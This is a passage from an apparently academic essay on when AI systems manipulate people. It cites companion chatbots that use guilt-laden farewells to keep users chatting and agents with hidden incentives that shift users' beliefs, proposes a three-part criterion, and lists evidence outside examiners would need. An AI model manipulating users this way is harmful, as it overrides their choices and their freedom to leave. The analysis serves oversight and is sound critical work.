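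The companion fails because it interferes with users' freedom to leave. Leaving is their main means of controlling slower changes, such as the growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured over a month. The interference therefore matters, even though a delay of a minute and a half is trivial in itself and does not show that anyone came to want the chatbot more. The companion would pass on this feature if it simply said goodbye. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used a manipulative farewell in its 200 replies. It also sold no premium extras at the time, so its makers had less to gain by keeping people in the chat.

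### A criterion for manipulation

These verdicts suggest that an AI system manipulates a person when three conditions hold. First, it changes what she wants or chooses by means that would work about as well if she had no good reason to change. Second, she has not freely agreed to those means. Third, the system's design or training favoured them because of their effect on people. Influence can meet these conditions even if nobody intended this, and even if it is open or beneficial.

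Showing a drinker an honest liver test result is not manipulation, because the result should worry him only if his liver is damaged. An AI companion's hint that it has one more thing to say is manipulation by this criterion, because it keeps people talking whether or not the companion has anything worth hearing. The criterion does not cover every wrong, such as coercion.

This criterion rules out little ordinary teaching, though critics could say that it rules out both teaching and advertising. A teacher's enthusiasm may get pupils to try a subject, but the subject then has to keep their interest. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic warnings about smoking as non-rational persuasion that does not clearly seem manipulative. The criterion can explain why, as a photograph of a smoker's lung frightens people because of what smoking really does.

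The advertisement with a car on an empty mountain road counts as mildly manipulative, since the road would make a bad car look just as appealing. This is an acceptable drawback of the criterion, because the viewer knows that it is an advertisement and can take a test drive, and mild manipulation need not be illegal. A chatbot selling the same car would deserve more suspicion, because it could adjust its approach to the viewer's answers over months of conversations that nobody else sees.

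Another objection is that the criterion misses slow drift in preferences that nobody chose. It does cover some of this drift. A company that keeps whichever version of a feed people watch longest has selected that version's methods for their effect, even if no engineer knows what they are. In other cases the drift is a by-product, as when people grow fond of a style of music merely because a feed plays it often, although nothing in the training favoured that change.

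Such a by-product is not manipulation under the criterion, and broadening the criterion to include it would make a local radio station manipulative too. But the company may still wrong its users through neglect if it could have foreseen a serious change and never looked for one. If it finds the change, learns that users object and carries on because viewing has risen, it is now choosing the drift.

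### Evidence for an outside examiner

Each condition calls for different evidence:

| Condition | What an examiner would need |
|---|---|
| Real consent | What users saw before they started, and a test of whether they understood the aim and methods |
| Freedom to leave | Exit data: replies to goodbyes, steps needed to cancel, and how many people stay after trying to go |
| Engagement of judgement | Experiments on whether the influence works equally well when its claims are false or the change would not suit the user |
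| Whose purpose | Training objectives, and the measures that staff used to choose between versions |
| No use of basic needs as leverage | What a user loses by refusing, such as access to lessons, care or work |
| Reversibility | Long-run measurements of what people want after they stop using the system |
| Independent checking | Full test results, including unfavourable ones, and enough access to repeat the tests |

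Outsiders can collect some of this without a company's help. De Freitas and colleagues recorded what the apps said to a simulated user, though this method cannot show what real people come to want. Only 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations on Flourish contained a goodbye, so an examiner who looked only at farewells would miss most departures. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, so the most engaged users would meet a manipulative farewell most often.

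Short experiments can measure changes in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Lasting changes in desire take longer to detect, and the company that runs the system usually holds the necessary records. Carroll and colleagues note that system owners have no obvious incentive to allow independent oversight, and that research on a live system typically breaches the user agreement.

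A regulator could require a company to compare its usual feed with one trained without using viewing time, a comparison missing from the field experiments. The regulator should also see the versions the company rejected. If the company repeatedly rejected feeds because people watched them less, even though users said they preferred them, those decisions would be better evidence of its purpose than its published principles.
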